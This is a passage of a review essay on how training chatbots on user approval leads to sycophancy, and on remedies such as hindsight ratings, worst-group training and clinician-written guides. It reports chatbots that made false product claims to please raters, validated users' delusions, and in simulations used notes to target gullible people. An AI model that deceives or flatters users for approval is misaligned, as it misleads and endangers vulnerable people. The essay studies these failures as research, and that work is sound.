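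The main test was a shopping task in which a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. A language model played the customer, decided what to buy and picked which of two conversations it preferred. For one chatbot, it picked right after deciding what to buy, and for the other, it first found out whether the product had the feature. The chatbots had seven or eight billion parameters and were trained on 10,000 comparisons per task.

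When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose throughout training while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings correctly told the customer that none did. Results were similar for restaurant and course recommendations.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the chatbot again and could return the product.

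| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that recorded only the first rating would have shown almost no difference and might have favoured the worse chatbot. The trial is good evidence that the timing of a rating alone can make a chatbot mislead people, and correcting the problem barely reduced immediate satisfaction. But the problem was false claims about products, which is quite different from validating a troubled person's beliefs. Scores on a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, differed only slightly, at 0.685 for the starting model, 0.700 for the version trained on immediate ratings and 0.667 for the hindsight version.

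Personal advice would be harder to simulate because its outcome can't be looked up the way a television's resolution can. Nobody knows whether the woman who stops her tablets will relapse. Suppose that 30 per cent of people in her position relapse within the simulated period. She would rate the reply that called her brave 5 if she stayed well and 1 if she relapsed, and the reply that sent her to her psychiatrist 4 in either case. The careful reply has the higher average, 4 against 3.8, but she would prefer the one that called her brave in 70 per cent of comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons would favour calling her brave. Hindsight feedback would favour the careful reply only if the evaluator gave numerical ratings or saw many possible futures at once.

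Hindsight ratings also depend on the person finding out how the advice turned out. The shoppers learned at once whether the product was right, whereas most of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs showed no sign of discovering the error. Hindsight ratings therefore address active selection when vulnerable people approve of advice because they misjudge its consequences, but help much less when a person's delusion would also shape how she interprets the outcome.

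Anderson and colleagues describe other ways to reward long-term results. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, though researchers would first have to check that these habits predict better outcomes. A company could also train a model to predict how things will turn out from part of a conversation. The method that takes the most resources is to follow up with users and compare whole conversations by how much regret or clarity they led to. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer is reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation, and rating replies one at a time would not penalise that delay.

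### Training for the worst-served group

A different remedy still uses users' own preferences but stops the majority's from overriding everyone else's. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) began by measuring the problem with two groups of simulated users who had different preferences. A single reward model correctly predicted 70 per cent of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large.

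Their method has two stages. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its own users, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the chatbot on a new objective:

maximise the smallest, over all groups u, of E_π[r_u(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here r_u is the reward model for group u. At each step, training improves the replies for whichever group is currently worst off.

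GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbot's replies with the starting model's, judging them by each group's preferences. In one pair of groups, the new method won 57.5 per cent of comparisons for one group and 60 per cent for the other. Ordinary training on data with a ten-to-one split won 55.1 per cent for the majority and 45.1 per cent for the minority. The new method therefore did much better for the minority and apparently no worse for the majority, although the test used only 50 prompts and the sorting stage was trained on groups of equal size.

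The method works less well for small minorities. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the original experiments, in which most users wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The minority had to make up about 20 per cent of users before the method served it about as well as the majority. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's ratings, so a small group's model is unreliable. Mukherjee and colleagues instead use everyone's ratings to learn which features of a reply matter, and each group's ratings only to estimate how much weight that group gives them. This raised win rates by up to 20 per cent over the earlier method and helped most when the minority was small.

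Even so, only 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, far below 20 per cent. The sorting stage also needs several ratings from the same person and assumes that people stay in one group, but vulnerability can come and go.

Worst-group training addresses underweighting but could make active selection worse. In the invented population B, vulnerable users prefer candour but the majority outvotes them. If the chatbot must treat everyone alike, the less satisfied group's approval is 60 per cent with candour and 50 per cent with validation, so the method selects candour, which protects vulnerable users. In population A, vulnerable users approve of the validation that harms them. The less satisfied group with candour is the vulnerable users, at 40 per cent approval, and with validation it is the majority, at 65 per cent. The method would therefore select validation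 for everyone, which raises vulnerable users' approval but harms them. To protect vulnerable users in both populations, it would have to compare the groups' welfare instead of their approval.

### Clinicians' judgment

Clinicians can reject a reply that the user would have welcomed, so their judgment could help under either explanation. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). These clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's answers and rated their safety. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and used the guides in training and testing.

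In one published example, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new model's reply takes the fear seriously but states that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It also suggests ways to calm down and asks about contacting a professional or a friend. The weaker models in *Lost in Delusion* often failed to acknowledge the user's feelings while rejecting the false premise.

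OpenAI reported three kinds of result.

| Subject | Undesired replies, as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, August GPT-5 → October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in undesired replies in live use since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | −39% | 27% → 92% acceptable | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | −52% | 77% → 91% acceptable | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | −42% | 50% → 97% acceptable | About 80% |

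The column of clinicians' ratings is the most useful because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's automated graders, but it also shows the smallest improvement. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of unacceptable replies fell by almost nine-tenths, from 73 to 8 per cent. The baselines may explain part of the gap between the clinicians' ratings and the automated results, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. But OpenAI trained and graded the model with the same guides, so the model may also have learned to satisfy the guides better than it satisfies clinicians.

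The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They reviewed about 1,800 replies, whereas ChatGPT may receive around 250,000 messages a day with signs of psychosis or mania. Because clinicians' time is scarce, their judgment can be applied to most conversations only through written rules and automated graders, which add their own errors.

The update shows that a company can make replies to vulnerable users considerably safer. It gives little evidence on whether user ratings had made the earlier replies unsafe, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model that differed only in whose feedback it was trained on. OpenAI also measured the replies, not how users fared afterwards.

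The ideal replies the clinicians wrote may have mattered as much as their ratings. Yang and colleagues argue that changing only preference training may not be enough, because their open models were already sycophantic before that stage. They say developers should also choose earlier training data more carefully. Replies written by clinicians could serve as that data.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update that added "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs that the chatbot can consult in future conversations. A separate model writes them, and the company keeps them for a limited time. In difficult tests that spanned several conversations, they improved the rate of safe replies by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. The work covers these acute dangers, not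 delusions in general.

In simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots used similar notes to target gullible people, so the benefit of such notes depends on what training rewards. OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made everyday replies worse for other users, and found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

### OpenAI's release decisions since April 2025

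OpenAI also gave user approval less weight in deciding whether to release a model. In May 2025 it committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence against the model is testers' impressions. Under that rule, the testers who felt the April update was slightly off could have stopped it. The company also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would publish known limitations with each update.

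Another planned change was an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before launch. This might have caught the April problem, since vocal users noticed it within days. But the volunteers would probably be keen, confident users, and few are likely to be in a crisis.

In August, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It said that less time in the product was often a sign of success, but confirmed that it still looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. These aims can conflict. If the woman with the tablets talks to her psychiatrist and no longer needs to ask a chatbot about her medication, she has got what she came for, but she may count as a lost user. OpenAI did not say whether thumbs ratings were still a reward in training.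 The internal goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent came two months later.

Statements from 2026 are no more specific about ratings. *Who's in Charge?*, written mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes human feedback as still central to training after the first stage, although developers now often add synthetic data generated from written principles. OpenAI's announcements have concentrated on expert judgment and testing. The company has developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) credits physician-led evaluation for some of the progress in ChatGPT's health answers. None of these statements specifies the weight given to thumbs ratings or return visits, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI has reduced their influence.

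### What users know that automated judges miss

Removing user feedback altogether would also do damage. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much written complaints help a model improve faulty answers. They took 500 difficult requests with good answers and had a model insert an error into each answer in four different ways, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Another model then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with a simulated user's comment and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

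| | Small model, no feedback | Small model, with feedback | Large model, no feedback | Large model, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors fixed | 42.7% | 77.9% | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Real complaints resolved | 26% | 53% | 70% | 89% |

Feedback helped both models, including the one that could already find most errors on its own. The figures for real complaints are less certain because the automated check for whether a problem had been solved agreed only weakly with human annotators.

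The researchers then asked a strong language model to choose the better answer in cases where only the one written with feedback had solved the problem. For real complaints, it chose the corrected answer in 34 per cent of the large model's cases and 54 per cent of the small model's. A company that replaced its users with an automated judge would often reward the answer that did not address the complaint. Such judges can also be more sycophantic than people, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found when they tested the three leading chatbots.

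This strongly supports keeping users' corrections but only weakly supports rewarding their praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed positive feedback from the data because it gave the model nothing to fix. A complaint is useful when the user knows something the model doesn't, but a user who welcomes harmful validation is usually unaware of something relevant.

Their filtering could also discard the complaints that matter most here. They kept only feedback that should apply to every future user with the same question, about 48 per cent of what they found. If a man with bipolar disorder objected that the chatbot should not have encouraged his plan to work through the night, a filter like this might treat his objection as a personal preference and discard it, although it contains the information that would protect people like him.

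### The protests over GPT-4o

Removing a model that people like also has a downside. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Yang and colleagues describe a backlash from people who had come to depend on GPT-4o. Anderson and colleagues cite the episode as their example of users complaining that an assistant had become cold.

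People who relied on GPT-4o for company suffered a real loss when it disappeared, whether or not it had been good for them. But we can't tell from the protests how many users felt this way, or whether they missed harmful validation or only a familiar, friendly manner. Gratitude can also be a warning sign. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that in March 2025 Sam Altman began receiving apparently appreciative emails about conversations in which users felt understood as never before. In some of those conversations, the chatbot was validating delusions.

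How much user satisfaction falls seems to depend on how much a company changes at once. GPT-5 replaced the chatbot's whole personality for everybody, and people noticed immediately. The safety summaries affect only rare conversations, and users had no meaningful preference about them in ordinary conversations. Hindsight training left immediate ratings almost unchanged. A company may therefore be able to remove much harmful validation without making its chatbot cold, though none of these trials measured how vulnerable users rated the safer replies.

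### Is it paternalistic to override approval?

Some people object in principle to training a chatbot on anything other than what its users want. Adults are entitled to make their own decisions, including bad ones, and a company that optimises for "well-being" has to choose a contested idea of a good life and apply it to millions of people. An assistant that keeps questioning its users could also seem moralising and drive them away.

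Anderson and colleagues accept that the danger is real. They propose that companies leave the ordinary assistant as it is and add at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. When it disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or leave the mode. The researchers concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want companies to audit those too.

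Anderson and colleagues also point out that the current approach is not neutral. Training on approval and return visits already influences how people live, and nobody asked users to agree to that objective. They cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants readily took a chatbot's personal advice but their well-being did not improve.

The proposal answers the objection well for people who can recognise when they need to be challenged, but less well for vulnerable users. Someone certain of a delusion has no reason to choose a mode that will question it, and could switch the mode off as soon as it did. Anderson and colleagues suggest the mode should check for patterns such as lost sleep, rising distress or growing certainty based on weak evidence, then slow the conversation down and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. These checks would help only people who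 had already chosen the mode, unless companies also built them into the ordinary assistant.

A chatbot can often protect users without overriding their decisions. If it tells the woman that stopping her tablets suddenly can bring her illness back, she can still stop them, but her decision will be better informed. The charge of paternalism is stronger when a company refuses a request, alerts another person or keeps notes on a user's state of mind without giving the user a clear choice. Those measures may be justified when someone's life is in danger, but the claim that the chatbot should not have called the woman brave isn't enough to justify them.
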